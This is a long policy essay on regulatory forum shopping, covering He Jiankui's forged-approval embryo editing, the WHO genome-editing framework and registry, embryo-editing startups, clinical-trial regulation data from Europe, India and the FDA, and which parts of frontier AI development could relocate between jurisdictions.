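No genuine ethics committee seems to have reviewed He Jiankui's experiment. The registry entry listed a Shenzhen hospital as having approved it. According to Reuters' *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*, the hospital denied taking part in any such work, and the signatures on the approval form were suspected forgeries. Grens's *Scientist Forged Ethical Reviews for CRISPRed Babies* reports that a government investigation concluded in January 2019 that He had fabricated ethics documents. The consent form told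 the couples that the project was AIDS vaccine research.

He Jiankui applied to register his trial only weeks before the news broke, too late to warn anyone. The entry gave 7 March 2017 as the start of the study, and he had long since recruited couples affected by HIV. On 8 November 2018 the registry told him that the trial did not meet its requirements. Twenty days later he had still not answered its questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. By his own account the twins were born early that November, while others put the birth in October. BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* found a second late entry, for an experiment on a different gene.

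A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Little in the published rules of 2018 would have led him to expect such a heavy penalty.

He Jiankui worked in his own country, breaking its rules and using false documents, so this was not forum shopping and stricter rules in other countries would not have stopped him. But his experiment showed that one scientist with access to a fertility clinic could produce gene-edited babies, and the next one might choose a country that has no rules against it.

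### What the WHO committee recommended

In response, WHO set up an expert committee of 18 members from all its regions. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge, co-chaired it. WHO left the question of safety to a separate commission of scientific academies.

On the committee's advice, WHO's director-general issued a policy statement in July 2019 calling it irresponsible for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of germline editing at that time and asking regulators not to approve any. WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), which contains the committee's recommendations, claims that regulators did as he asked. It gives the example of Russia, where the health ministry announced that it would not approve a scientist's plan to edit embryos. The statement may have helped, but the ministry also pointed to existing restrictions, so it might have refused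 anyway.

The committee published its governance framework alongside the recommendations in July 2021, as a handbook for ministries, regulators and hospitals, with values, possible tools, questions to ask and worked scenarios. *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (UN News, 2021) describes one scenario, which concerns editing to improve athletes' performance. The committee also considered three models for a permanent international body, including the UN's climate panel. All would have cost far more than anyone was spending on the subject, and the committee proposed an "ongoing international process" instead.

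On research and medical travel, the committee wanted the director-general to declare that genome-editing research should take place only in countries with their own policy and oversight. This would reverse the usual assumption that a clinic may do whatever the law does not mention. WHO and other organisations would help interested countries write the missing rules.

The committee accepted that people have good reasons to cross borders, such as a long waiting list at home or a religious ban on an effective treatment. It objected to researchers and clinics that choose a country only to avoid oversight, particularly if patients from better-regulated countries get most of the benefit.

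The proposal would exclude countries with no rules, but it has a large gap, since a country that wrote permissive rules to attract clinics and appointed someone to apply them would arguably qualify. A declaration is also not binding, though it could have given funders, journals and investors a simple question to ask before they supported a project abroad.

The recommendation on confidential reporting responded more directly to the He Jiankui case. The committee wanted a clear channel for reporting illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe work, with a transparent investigation process and protection for whoever reported. WHO would receive the reports at first and pass each one to whichever regulator, ministry, scientific academy, journal or funder could best act on it. The committee thought no single organisation could cover everything, and that such a mechanism should eventually extend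 to other emerging technologies.

Informal pressure had already worked a few times. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist on the committee, cited scientists in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey who had been pressed not to go ahead with controversial experiments (Medical Xpress, 2021). All of them had let their plans become known. A formal reporting channel would matter more when a scientist keeps such plans secret, because then only a colleague or an employee can report them.

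WHO promised in July 2021 to convene people to design the reporting channel. Its overview page, *Human genome editing*, lists medical travel and the reporting of illegal research among the remaining challenges but mentions no such channel. The only policy statement it mentions is the one from 2019. WHO may have done more than the page records, but if a channel exists, leaving it off the page makes it harder for people such as fertility clinic nurses to find and use it.

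The committee also asked WHO to begin a review of its recommendations within three years and to finish it within 18 months of starting, so by January 2026 at the latest. The overview page doesn't mention a review either. Lack of funding may be part of the explanation. The committee had warned against "unfunded mandates" and noted that the COVID-19 pandemic would limit attention and resources.

### How a trial reaches the registry

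Of the recommendations, the registry, which WHO launched in August 2019, progressed furthest. Suppose a hospital in Shanghai wants to treat cancer patients with CRISPR-edited immune cells. It enters the trial in China's registry, one of the national and regional databases that WHO calls primary registries. WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform collects records from all these databases. The genome-editing registry searches the platform for terms such as "gene editing" and "CRISPR" and displays the matches.

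WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020) explains that researchers cannot register a trial directly with the genome-editing registry. The registry is in effect a saved search of records they have already entered elsewhere. It is therefore cheap to run and spares researchers extra paperwork, but it misses any trial that they have not entered elsewhere or have described in words that don't match the search terms.

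*Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* (Jurić, Zlatin and Marušić, 2022) tested how well WHO's search worked. In November 2020, the researchers combined the search results with trials listed in two published reviews, which gave 122 records. They discarded 41 as duplicates or as unrelated to editing patients' cells. WHO's search had found 68 of the remaining 81 trials. The other 13 were also in public registries, but the researchers knew of them only from the reviews.

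A search misses trials when registrants describe them vaguely. In 33 of the 81 records, registrants did not state which editing tool the trial used. Li and Li (2026), in *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*, found a product that is listed only as a "genetically modified" cell in its own entry but as base-edited in another.

WHO does not publish a running total of the studies in its human genome editing registry. Li and Li counted 148 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, on 17 September 2026. WHO's platform also covers China's registry, which in 2020 held 12 of the 81 trials that appeared in no other registry, so the WHO list is probably longer than 148. The count depends heavily on the search. Li and Li retrieved 212 records by searching the treatment description for editing terms, and would have retrieved 285 if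 they had searched every field.

All of these are clinical trials, which the registry's first phase covers, and nearly all concern somatic editing. The second phase was to cover laboratory research on human embryos, and on eggs, sperm or their precursor cells that scientists will use to make embryos, even when nobody intends a pregnancy. Covering this research matters for heritable editing because a scientist would normally practise on embryos in a dish before transferring one to a woman.

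The second phase does not seem to have begun. In mid-2026 WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, the main page for the project, still described that phase in the future tense. The committee had changed its plans by 2021, when it recommended that WHO help scientists create a separate registry for laboratory work, which still needed a host organisation.

Listing a trial can also do harm. The committee described stem-cell clinics that entered unproven treatments in trial registries so that desperate patients would mistake them for proper research. WHO's page carries a disclaimer that WHO doesn't endorse the trials. The committee asked WHO to go further by listing a trial only after an appropriate ethics committee had approved it, and by having experts flag trials of concern. Checking approval would have taken much work, since only 13 of the 81 records that Jurić and colleagues examined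 gave an approval date or document number.

### Would it have exposed He Jiankui in time?

If WHO's registry had existed in 2018, it would have included He Jiankui's trial, but even an entry copied within an hour would have appeared months after the embryo transfer. The registry's search would have picked up the trial because its title included the words "gene editing". Jurić and colleagues found the record in 2020, with the status "withdrawn", and it was the only one involving embryos. The twins' mother must have been pregnant by the spring of 2018, but He Jiankui did not apply to the Chinese registry until that autumn.

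The public record helped expose He Jiankui. A journalist at MIT Technology Review found his registry documents and broke the story on 25 November 2018, a day before the announcement. However, He Jiankui was about to reveal his experiment at the Hong Kong summit anyway.

If He Jiankui had registered his trial on time, in March 2017, regulators would have had most of a year to step in, provided somebody read the entry and doubted it. The entry would have shown a forged ethics approval from a real hospital. The WHO committee's later proposal to require approval before listing a trial would not have helped unless someone had called the hospital, which would presumably have denied approving the trial, as it did in 2018. A scientist who forges an approval and misleads couples about the purpose of the research is also unlikely to register on time.

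The second phase might have given an earlier warning, because it would have covered his practice work on embryos, but it also relies on the scientist to report that work. Confidential reporting would have had a better chance of giving that warning. Somebody has to collect the eggs, inject them, watch the embryos grow and transfer them, so several people at the clinic probably knew enough to be uneasy.

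A clinic that sells editing as a treatment might never appear in the registry. In February 2025, doctors gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease an editing therapy designed for his particular mutation. They did so legally, under an FDA procedure for a single patient, but Li and Li's search of ClinicalTrials.gov found no record of that kind. A secret treatment in a country with no duty to register would be even harder to find than this celebrated and lawful one.

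### The embryo-editing companies

In 2025, several American companies began to talk openly about editing embryos. The table separates the companies' statements and reported plans from what they are known to have done. It draws mainly on Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (April 2026) and NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (late September 2026).

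| Company | Plans | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive, San Francisco | Find out whether embryo editing can be safe; possibly work in the United Arab Emirates | Raised a reported $30 million; still active in September 2026 |
| Bootstrap Bio | Edit embryos; possibly test gene editing on adults in Próspera, Honduras | Promotes genetic enhancement on its website; no reported trial |
| Manhattan Genomics | Edit embryos to prevent disease; get the US restrictions changed | Closed in March 2026 |
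| Origin Genomics, New York | Produce enough safety data to persuade Congress and foreign regulators | Tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos |

None of the four has reported starting a pregnancy, and neither Undark nor NPR describes any work by them abroad. The right-hand column therefore contains no cases of forum shopping, while the middle column contains two possible cases, with little evidence for either.

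The Wall Street Journal published the report about the Emirates in November 2025. *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays such reports, gives the figure of $30 million and names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the investors. It also quotes Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, as saying the company has no present plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials. His statement would still leave Preventive free to do its laboratory research in the Emirates, or to hold a trial there later.

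Bootstrap Bio co-founder Chase Denecke suggested in a podcast interview that the company might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone known for its loose regulation of clinical studies. The idea is less alarming than it sounds because edits to an adult's body cells do not pass to children. Choosing Próspera for its rules would still be forum shopping, and experience there might make it easier to propose embryo work later.

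Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, blamed a conflict between the founders for the company's closure, which no regulator had caused. Cross (2026), in *Q&A*, writes that the company aimed to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business. It launched in August 2025 as the Manhattan Project, named after the programme that built the atomic bomb, and soon changed its name. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which announced in March 2026 that it would operate only in the United States, under independent ethics oversight.

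When NPR visited Origin's laboratory that September, the company had got its editing tools into human cells carrying a mutation linked to breast cancer and was trying to correct the mutation. Tie called this work "the very first step".

Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in California in 2025 that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that year that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Both estimates could be right, because somebody could implant edited embryos before anyone knows whether it is safe.

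### What has held the companies back

Technical limits are probably the main restraint on embryo editing for now. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and in a 2020 experiment nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of unintended edits. Base editing and prime editing, two newer methods, change DNA without cutting both strands and make far fewer mistakes, but scientists have tested them much less in embryos than in other cells.

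Checking the result of an edit remains difficult even with better tools. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, or change different cells in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and even if those are fine, the rest may carry a harmful change that the child could pass on. A company that hopes to attract paying parents has good reason to fear such a birth. But He Jiankui went ahead with cruder tools, so these technical limits deter only people who care about the result or about being sued.

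In the United States, the law restrains them too. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider, or extra clause, to its annual spending bills. It prevents the FDA from considering any proposal for a clinical study with gene-edited embryos. Since such a study needs the FDA's permission, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is in effect illegal. The rider doesn't forbid laboratory work, so Origin can do its present research in New York. It expires with each spending bill unless Congress renews it.

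Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks the rider has "held a line" and given the public time to debate. That seems right for the United States, but the rider has no effect on a clinic in another country, and it may even make moving abroad more attractive. For a company that wants to sell embryo editing, the saving from lighter rules (S in the decision rule) includes the value of its whole business, because the rider bars the FDA from reviewing its application, however good the evidence is.

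Lifting the rider would therefore give a careful company a reason to stay and submit to the FDA's review. It would also bring legal embryo editing closer in the world's richest market, and some critics fear this would lead to children designed for height or intelligence. Whether lifting the rider is worth that risk depends mostly on how many companies would otherwise leave, and so far none is known to have left.

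Patents are a further obstacle. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses base and prime editing, and its written licences forbid any use of its CRISPR technologies for human germline modification. A company that broke this ban could also lose its licence for profitable work on ordinary patients. But non-profit institutions need no written licence for internal research, and the WHO committee pointed out that a patent applies only in the countries that granted it. An unscrupulous clinic could choose a country where the patent doesn't apply, just as it might choose one to avoid an ethics committee. Origin says it has its own editing tools, and it is testing some designed with the help of AI. The licence ban won't apply to any tools that fall outside the Broad's patents.

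Financial considerations hold the companies back mostly because the medical market is so small. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing adds to this option mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 estimate covering 19 disorders put such cases at fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay enough to attract venture capital.

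Demand could be wider than that estimate suggests. One couple who gave Origin three embryos, and also invested in the company, want to avoid passing on a mutation that leads to bowel cancer. Testing had identified one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Repairing affected embryos would give such couples more chances. But the leading methods edit embryos before anyone can test them, so the clinic would have to edit the healthy ones too.

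Even with these couples, preventing rare diseases seems unlikely to become a trillion-dollar business. Berry argued that germline modification makes sense only for enhancement, and Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, suspects the companies privately agree. Tie denies this and says Origin only wants to help people have healthy children. If Urnov is right, weak medical demand will not discourage investors for long.

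Reputation has mattered more than the lack of binding international rules might suggest. Tie has to explain in interviews that He Jiankui, with whom she was once personally involved, has no part in Origin. Preventive depends on respected advisers, including a co-inventor of prime editing and the fertility specialist Paula Amato, who has criticised some people in these companies as naive. Such advisers would probably leave if Preventive rushed into a secret pregnancy abroad, but a company that never had their support would not face that risk.

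### The birth after a transfer in Mexico

A doctor who thinks the science is ready can go abroad to carry out a procedure that regulators at home have not approved. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, treated a Jordanian woman who carried a fatal disease in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have a little DNA of their own. His team moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, fertilised the donor's egg, and transferred the embryo to her in Mexico. She had a boy in April 2016. The FDA had never approved the procedure, and Zhang said at the time that Mexico had no rules against it.

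This was much closer to forum shopping than anything He Jiankui did, and unlike the plans for Próspera and the Emirates, it was carried out. Unlike embryo editing, Zhang's procedure replaced the mitochondria without rewriting any genes. Choosing a male embryo was a safeguard because children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so a boy would not be expected to pass the change on.

Congress first passed the rider a few months after the transfer, so it was not why Zhang went to Mexico. When he later asked the FDA to discuss a trial in the United States, the rider prevented the agency from considering one. In August 2017 the FDA wrote to him about exporting the embryo and told him to stop advertising the procedure to American patients.

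## Whether common standards reduced forum shopping

John Zhang was unusually open about Mexico's lack of rules on his procedure. Most sponsors don't hint at their motives, so the evidence on whether common standards reduced forum shopping is mainly indirect.

If common standards reduced forum shopping, differences between countries' rules should now have less influence on where trials take place. Studies refused by a committee in one country should go ahead less often in another, and sponsors that break the rules abroad should be more likely to get caught. Refused studies are almost impossible to count because none of the four standards sets up a shared record of refusals. Nobody records the studies that companies dropped because they expected a refusal either, although deterring such studies may be a good standard's greatest effect. Trial locations are easy to count but hard to interpret,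 since sponsors also choose places with many patients and cheap hospitals.

### Do trials move towards lighter rules?

The largest before-and-after comparison concerns privacy law, not research ethics. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* covers 249,387 trials registered on the American site ClinicalTrials.gov between January 2011 and July 2021. The researchers fitted a straight line to the monthly number of trials before May 2018, when the EU's privacy regulation took effect, and tested whether later numbers departed from it. In countries without such laws, phase 1 and phase 2 trials (the smaller early ones) rose well above the old trend, but phase 3 trials (the large ones that companies run before seeking approval) did not. Between the two years before May 2018 and the two years after, industry-funded trials increased by 18% in the countries without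 privacy laws and stayed level in the others.

This is roughly what forum shopping would look like, since small trials are easier to move and companies have the clearest motive to move them. The increase also tended to be larger in countries with fewer civil liberties. But among the countries with privacy protection, the five largest falls included those in Japan, South Korea and Israel, which had not adopted the EU's regulation. The researchers grouped them with the EU because the EU considers their protection adequate. If the regulation had driven trials away, the largest falls would probably be inside the EU. Even if it did move trials, that would show only that differences in rules matter, which is a reason to want common standards but not evidence that they work.

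Approval time may also affect where companies run trials. *Economic Efficiency of Countries' Clinical Review Processes and Competitiveness*, a study of European systems built around ethics committees, links faster trial starts to a country's appeal to drug companies. But a committee that meets every week can be as strict as one that meets every two months, so a sponsor that prefers the weekly committee is not necessarily forum shopping.

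Other work gives less support to the idea that sponsors seek out the cheapest or most lenient country. Haeussler and Rake (2017), in *The changing geography of clinical research*, tried to explain the number of trials in countries outside the traditional centres of North America, Western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. From 2002 to 2012, countries that published more scientific articles hosted more trials, while countries with higher price levels hosted no fewer. South Korea went from fewer than 11 trials a year to almost 478, with a trial run in four countries counted as a quarter of a trial in each. India, which many regarded as the main destination for offshore trials, stayed at around 130 a year after an early rise. The main regressions include no measure of how strict each country's rules were, so they cannot rule out forum shopping, but they suggest that a country attracts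 trials largely through its scientists.

India is also a useful case because it has both loosened and tightened its rules. Until January 2005, a company testing a foreign drug there had to stay one phase behind its trials elsewhere, so a drug in phase 3 in the United States could only be in phase 2 in India. In *Did relaxing clinical trial regulation enhance the stock of scientific knowledge*, Rake and Haeussler found 725 phase 3 trials with an Indian site that started between 2002 and 2012, only three of them before the government dropped the rule.

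Much of that apparently enormous effect may not be real. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in July 2005, so sponsors had less reason to register earlier trials. India also introduced patents on medicines in 2005, which gave foreign companies another reason to run trials there.

India tightened its rules in 2013, after a lawsuit over trials that had enrolled people without proper consent. There were 306 applications in 2011, 480 in 2012 and 207 in 2013, according to government figures given to the Parliament of India. The fall is smaller when measured from 2011, because 2012 was unusually busy. Permissions fell from 253 in 2012 to 73 in 2013, and The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that another 162 approved trials went on hold after the Supreme Court intervened. According to figures given to the Parliament of India (2019), permissions recovered to 129 in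 2016 and 213 in 2017, by which time the regulator had kept some of the new protections and relaxed others.

These numbers don't show where the missing trials went. Some probably moved to other countries. Others may have been the kind the court wanted to stop, in which case the fall was partly a success.

### Europe's attempt at a single set of rules

The EU's 2001 directive on clinical trials should be a better test, because it tried to give every member state the same requirements. Most countries began applying it around 2004. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) tracked applications in six countries from 2001 to 2009. The table gives the average change per year.

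| Country | All trials | Commercial sponsors | Non-commercial sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | +1.3% | +13.0% |
| Spain | +2.5% | +3.1% | +0.7% |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | −2.0% | −1.9% |
| Germany | −2.3% | no figure | no figure |
| France | −3.0% | −2.8% | −3.4% |
| United Kingdom | −5.3% | −0.4% | −15.2% |

The British figures leave out phase 1 trials, and the German decline could be due to chance.

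*The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* describes critics' predictions that companies would avoid the extra costs by moving trials to less developed countries. In the United Kingdom, which had the steepest decline, companies' applications fell by only 12% between the three years before the change and the three years after. Applications from universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors fell by 57%, from 592 a year to 256.

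Hartmann concluded that the directive had not harmonized the requirements. An EU directive sets a goal and lets each country choose how to reach it, and *National Differences in Requirements for Ethical and Competent Authority Approval* describes how countries wrote this one into law differently. Italy did well largely because it helped academic researchers comply. It waived their fees, provided for the cost of trial drugs and put a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to fund independent research.

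The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012) gives worse figures for later years. Applications across the EU fell by 25% from 2007 to 2011. Companies needed twice as many staff to handle authorisation as before the directive, and the average delay before a trial could start had grown by 90%, to 152 days. CMAJ reports that many companies and researchers blamed the directive for driving trials to countries with lighter rules, but they had an interest in saying so because they wanted lighter rules in Europe. The Commission thought it wrong to blame the directive alone, and the financial crisis of those years is another plausible cause.

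The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which replaced the directive, applies directly in every member state and lets a sponsor make one application for several countries. It took effect in January 2022 and has not obviously brought trials back. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, reports in *60,000 fewer clinical trial places for Europeans* that the share of the world's commercial trials held in the European Economic Area fell from 22% in 2013 to 18% in 2018 and 12% in 2023. The world total grew by 38% over the decade, so the number in Europe fell by about a quarter. Yet Spain overtook Germany in 2023 as the country where most trials started, and EFPIA attributes this partly to Spain's quick and full adoption of the regulation.

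The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *New targets for clinical trials in Europe* gives an average of 200 new trials a month under the new system, and RAPS's *EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals* (2026) gives 208 a month for the first quarter of 2026. That rate is about 2,500 a year, far below the 3,800 applications in 2011, but the two systems may count multinational trials differently. Speed is easier to judge. The EU wants two-thirds of trials to start recruiting within 200 days of the application. Half did when it set this target, but the share was down to 40.5% in early 2026, according to EMA's *EU tracks progress towards 2030 clinical trial targets* (2026).

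A company that chooses Spain over Germany is probably looking for a quicker start, which is hardly forum shopping when both countries apply the same strict law. But the European figures support the earlier point that S, the saving from lighter rules, depends on how officials apply a law. Sponsors still had good reasons to prefer one country's authorities to another's, even under a binding regulation with identical wording everywhere.

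### The chance of getting caught

The best figures on detection come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit of the drugs and biological products the FDA approved in the 2008 financial year. Of the 121 applications the auditors could analyse, 80% contained foreign data, but only ten relied on foreign data alone. The FDA could not find eight other applications.

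Most of the foreign work took place in countries with strong rules. Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites. The often-quoted figure that 78% of participants were enrolled overseas is a little misleading because it includes some very large trials of biological products, one of which enrolled almost 83,000 people in Sweden. For drugs alone, the share was 57%. Central and South America deserved more attention because it had 26% of the foreign participants at only 7% of the foreign sites.

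FDA inspectors visited 45 of 6,485 foreign sites, or 0.7%, compared with 1.9% of American sites. They visited no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, where 13,628 people had enrolled.

The 0.7% rate is for a single site, and a company usually has many. If inspectors chose sites at random, a company with 50 foreign sites would have about a 30% chance of at least one visit. Inspectors prefer sites with many participants, so the sites that matter most to the result are more likely to be inspected. However, an inspector may find nothing wrong, and the FDA can throw out one site's data and keep the rest, which hurts the company much less than losing the whole trial. Most inspections also take place after the company has applied to sell the drug, which is too late to protect participants who never gave proper consent, though it can still protect future patients from a bad drug.

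Even a small p can deter a company with enough to lose. In the earlier example, where S was $10 million and C was $3 million, a sponsor that could lose $40 million would stay at home if the chance of refusal was at least 17.5%. If the company would lose a drug worth $1 billion, a 0.7% chance is enough, because 3 + 0.007 × 1,000 = 10. (The inspection rate is also 0.7%, but this is a coincidence, since most inspections don't end in refusal.) Rare inspections are a weak deterrent when a drug will earn little.

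These figures are old and cover a single year. The FDA had just agreed to cooperate with the EMA on inspections, so the chance of detection may have risen since. A fair test of the standards would need the same count for several later years.

Registration is the other main way to detect a breach. According to Haeussler and Rake, those who fail to register a trial in the United States can lose NIH funding and be fined up to $10,000 a day. The duty to register applies if the trial has an American site, tests a drug made in the United States or runs under an FDA investigational application. Phase 1 trials are exempt. A company that makes a drug abroad, tests it only abroad and doesn't involve the FDA in advance therefore doesn't have to register under these rules, although it is the kind of company most likely to be forum shopping.

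Medical journals ask for registration of trials in all phases, but the study of manuscripts rejected by The BMJ found that authors could often publish elsewhere after registering late. Compliance is easier to check for the duty to report results than for the duty to register. Haeussler and Rake point out that most critics of ClinicalTrials.gov complain about missing results, which anyone can look for once a trial is registered. An unregistered trial leaves no entry to check, so any compliance rate calculated from the registry will overstate how well sponsors comply.

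### The four standards compared

| | Declaration of Helsinki | CIOMS guidelines | ICH guideline E6 | WHO framework and registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | National doctors' associations | Experts, working with WHO | Regulators and drug companies; only regulators vote on adoption | An expert committee appointed by WHO |
| How it gains force | Ethics committees, journals, funders and some laws | Ethics committees and host governments | Regulators expect it before they rely on a trial | Governments, funders and journals can choose to apply it |
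| What a defector loses | Publication or funding; possibly a medical licence | Approval in one host country | Use of the results in major markets | Mainly reputation |
| How defection is found | Committee review and registration dates | Committee review | Monitors, inspectors and patient records | Registry searches, colleagues and journalists |
| How long a revision takes | 30 months for the 2024 text | About four years for the 2016 text | Just over five years of formal work, from November 2019, for the main text of the third revision | No known revision; the first version took over two years |
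| What it leaves out | Inspections; a definition of collaborative research | A duty to disclose earlier refusals | Access to the drug after the trial | Penalties; treatments that nobody registers |

On paper, the CIOMS guidelines do the most to change S and C, through their benchmark for risk and the duties they give sponsors towards the host country. But L is small, because a company that one host country refuses can still apply to a neighbouring country.

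The Declaration's new rule requiring approval in both countries would also lower S sharply if sponsors obeyed it. Its effect on L depends on the sponsor. A professor may run a trial mainly to publish the results, so a journal's refusal is a serious loss. A company can do without the article if the regulator accepts its data.

ICH's standard works mainly through L, the possible loss of several rich markets at once. It also lowers S, the savings from moving, because a sponsor can't avoid the paperwork by going to another country that applies the standard properly. It does far less about the ethical differences between countries. A company looking for a lenient placebo policy could comply fully with E6 and still save money by moving.

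WHO's registry can only raise p, the chance of discovery, which matters little when L, the sponsor's loss if discovered, is close to zero. With the same S and C as before, even certain discovery would not deter a sponsor who would lose less than $7 million from it. The framework would lower S if countries with no oversight stopped hosting genome-editing research, but nothing compels them to.

### Shared principles or control of the market?

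Whatever success the standards have had may have come from doctors, scientists and governments agreeing on what decent research requires. If so, we would expect sponsors to have followed the standards before anyone enforced them, and universities to have complied about as well as companies. The success may instead have come from a few large regulators controlling entry to the markets that companies need. In that case, we would expect compliance to be best among companies seeking approval from those regulators, and best on the points they care about.

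Europe's experience before the directive suggests that agreement on principles is not enough on its own. *Input analysis for two public consultations on the EU Clinical Trials Regulation* reports that the 1996 ICH guideline was widely accepted as the international standard, but member states applied it inconsistently and still differed on such basic matters as informed consent and how to weigh a trial's risks against its benefits. The surveys showing that doctors and trainees barely knew the Declaration also support this conclusion.

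Control of the market fits companies' behaviour better. The seven firms that told the FDA they already followed good clinical practice (GCP) had all submitted foreign studies to the agency. Market control also fits companies' ability to neglect duties the FDA does not impose. CIOMS guidelines give companies a duty to supply a successful drug to the host population, but the FDA does not require this, and the CIOMS duty has no comparable enforcement.

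Agreement on principles still helped. The American, European and Japanese regulators had to agree on one standard before they could demand it, and much of that standard, such as consent and committee review, came from older ethical texts. Colleagues also put pressure on scientists in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey over controversial genome-editing plans, though no drug approval was at stake.

Market control therefore seems to explain more of what drug companies do, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The countries with the most valuable markets also tend to have strong laws and experienced ethics committees, so the two causes are hard to separate. A better test would compare a company's trials of drugs meant for the United States with its trials, in the same country, of drugs it will sell only locally. If consent and record-keeping were much worse in the trials of locally sold drugs, the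 market would be the more likely cause.

### Sponsors who have nothing to sell

Non-commercial sponsors run about 40% of the trials in the EU, according to the European Commission. A hospital comparing two old blood-pressure drugs, for example, has no new medicine to sell, so a threat to refuse marketing approval does not affect it. Under the decision rule, such sponsors might seem the most likely to move their trials.

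Most non-commercial sponsors probably can't move their trials abroad. A professor who treats patients in Manchester cannot take a trial to Manila without finding new patients, colleagues and money. When the rules became more expensive to follow, many of these sponsors seem to have run fewer trials instead. *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* reports that drug trials without an outside commercial sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010, much like the fall Hartmann found in the United Kingdom. Losing these trials is a drawback of stricter standards, because companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might show an old, cheap drug to be just as good as theirs.

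Italy shows that a government can offset the cost. Its non-commercial applications rose from 153 a year before the directive to 260 afterwards, with the help of the waived fees and public funding. They fell in 2009, when a new decree set minimum insurance requirements for trials and many institutions began to limit how many trials their staff could start.

These academic sponsors had no drug to sell, but they still needed permission to run a trial. National law applied to them because their patients and hospitals were inside the country. It constrains a fertility clinic much less if the clinic's patients are willing to travel. Embryo-editing companies may have their whole business to gain by moving, and for them C may be little more than the price of a laboratory and some plane tickets.

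A home regulator can then act only on the parts of the business that remain in its jurisdiction. The FDA could not undo Zhang's transfer in Mexico, but it could tell him to stop advertising to American patients. If a clinic's doctors, investors and customers were all outside the United States, the FDA could not do even that.

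## What can move in frontier AI, and which rules apply

A frontier AI developer could leave a country and keep its users there by serving them over the internet, whereas a fertility clinic that moves abroad needs patients who are willing to fly to it. But the developer needs huge data centres and scarce chips, which are much harder to relocate than a laboratory.

### What a developer could relocate

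A developer can move some of its operations and leave the rest where they are. It could train a model in one country, keep its headquarters in another and sell in a hundred more.

| What moves | What the move takes | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Training run (the computation that produces or substantially changes a model) | Renting or building a data centre abroad | Chips, electricity and export controls |
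| Model weights (the numbers a model has learned) | Copying files | Fear of theft; running the model still takes chips |
| Staff | Visas, housing and probably higher pay | Some will refuse to go, and rivals will hire them |
| Legal seat | Lawyers, taxes and investors' consent | Little to gain where the rules follow the customers |
| Internal use | Often nothing, because many rules cover only released models | Rules that also cover use inside the company |
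| Public release | Leaving a country out of the launch | Lost sales there |

Model weights are by far the easiest thing to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than half an hour. Moving a company's legal seat takes longer and costs more. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) covers a company much smaller than the frontier developers. A few million dollars would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

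Training runs are the hardest to move. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that governments can control frontier training because it depends on large, visible buildings and a very concentrated supply chain. At many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Nobody could hide or quickly move the site needed for the largest training run possible by 2030. Belfield estimated that this run would need tens of millions of chips of the kind leading developers used in 2024, and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

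His argument assumes that better models will keep requiring more computing power. He concedes that the argument would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread one training run over many smaller sites. There is already some reason for caution, because Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, although larger initial runs still help. A developer might therefore do the initial run under one country's rules and some of the later work, which can add dangerous abilities, under another's.

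### Release without approval

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, so L, the possible loss in the decision rule, is large for drug trials.

In most countries a developer can release a new AI model without asking anyone for permission. A regulator that objects has to find the problem, prove that it breaks a rule and act, while customers are already using the model. If the developer has let people download the weights, a recall is practically impossible, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

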